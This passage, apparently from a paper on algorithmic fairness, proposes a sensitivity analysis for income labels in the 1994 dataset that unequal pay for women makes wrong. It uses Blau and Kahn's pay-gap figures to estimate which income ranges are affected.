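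A sensitivity analysis is more feasible, because the dollar incomes in the rebuilt dataset and research on pay can give a plausible range for δ. If women earn 92% of what they would earn under equal treatment, the label is wrong for women with incomes between $46,000 and $50,000. If they earn 79%, the range starts at $39,500. The employer could count the women in each range and check whether a fairness finding still holds with that many wrong labels. Blau and Kahn's 92% and 79% describe hourly pay in 2010, so an analysis of the 1994 data would need estimates for that year. It would also cover only errors caused by unequal pay for women, and not those for a man whose employer underpays him or an heir whose dividends raise his income above $50,000.
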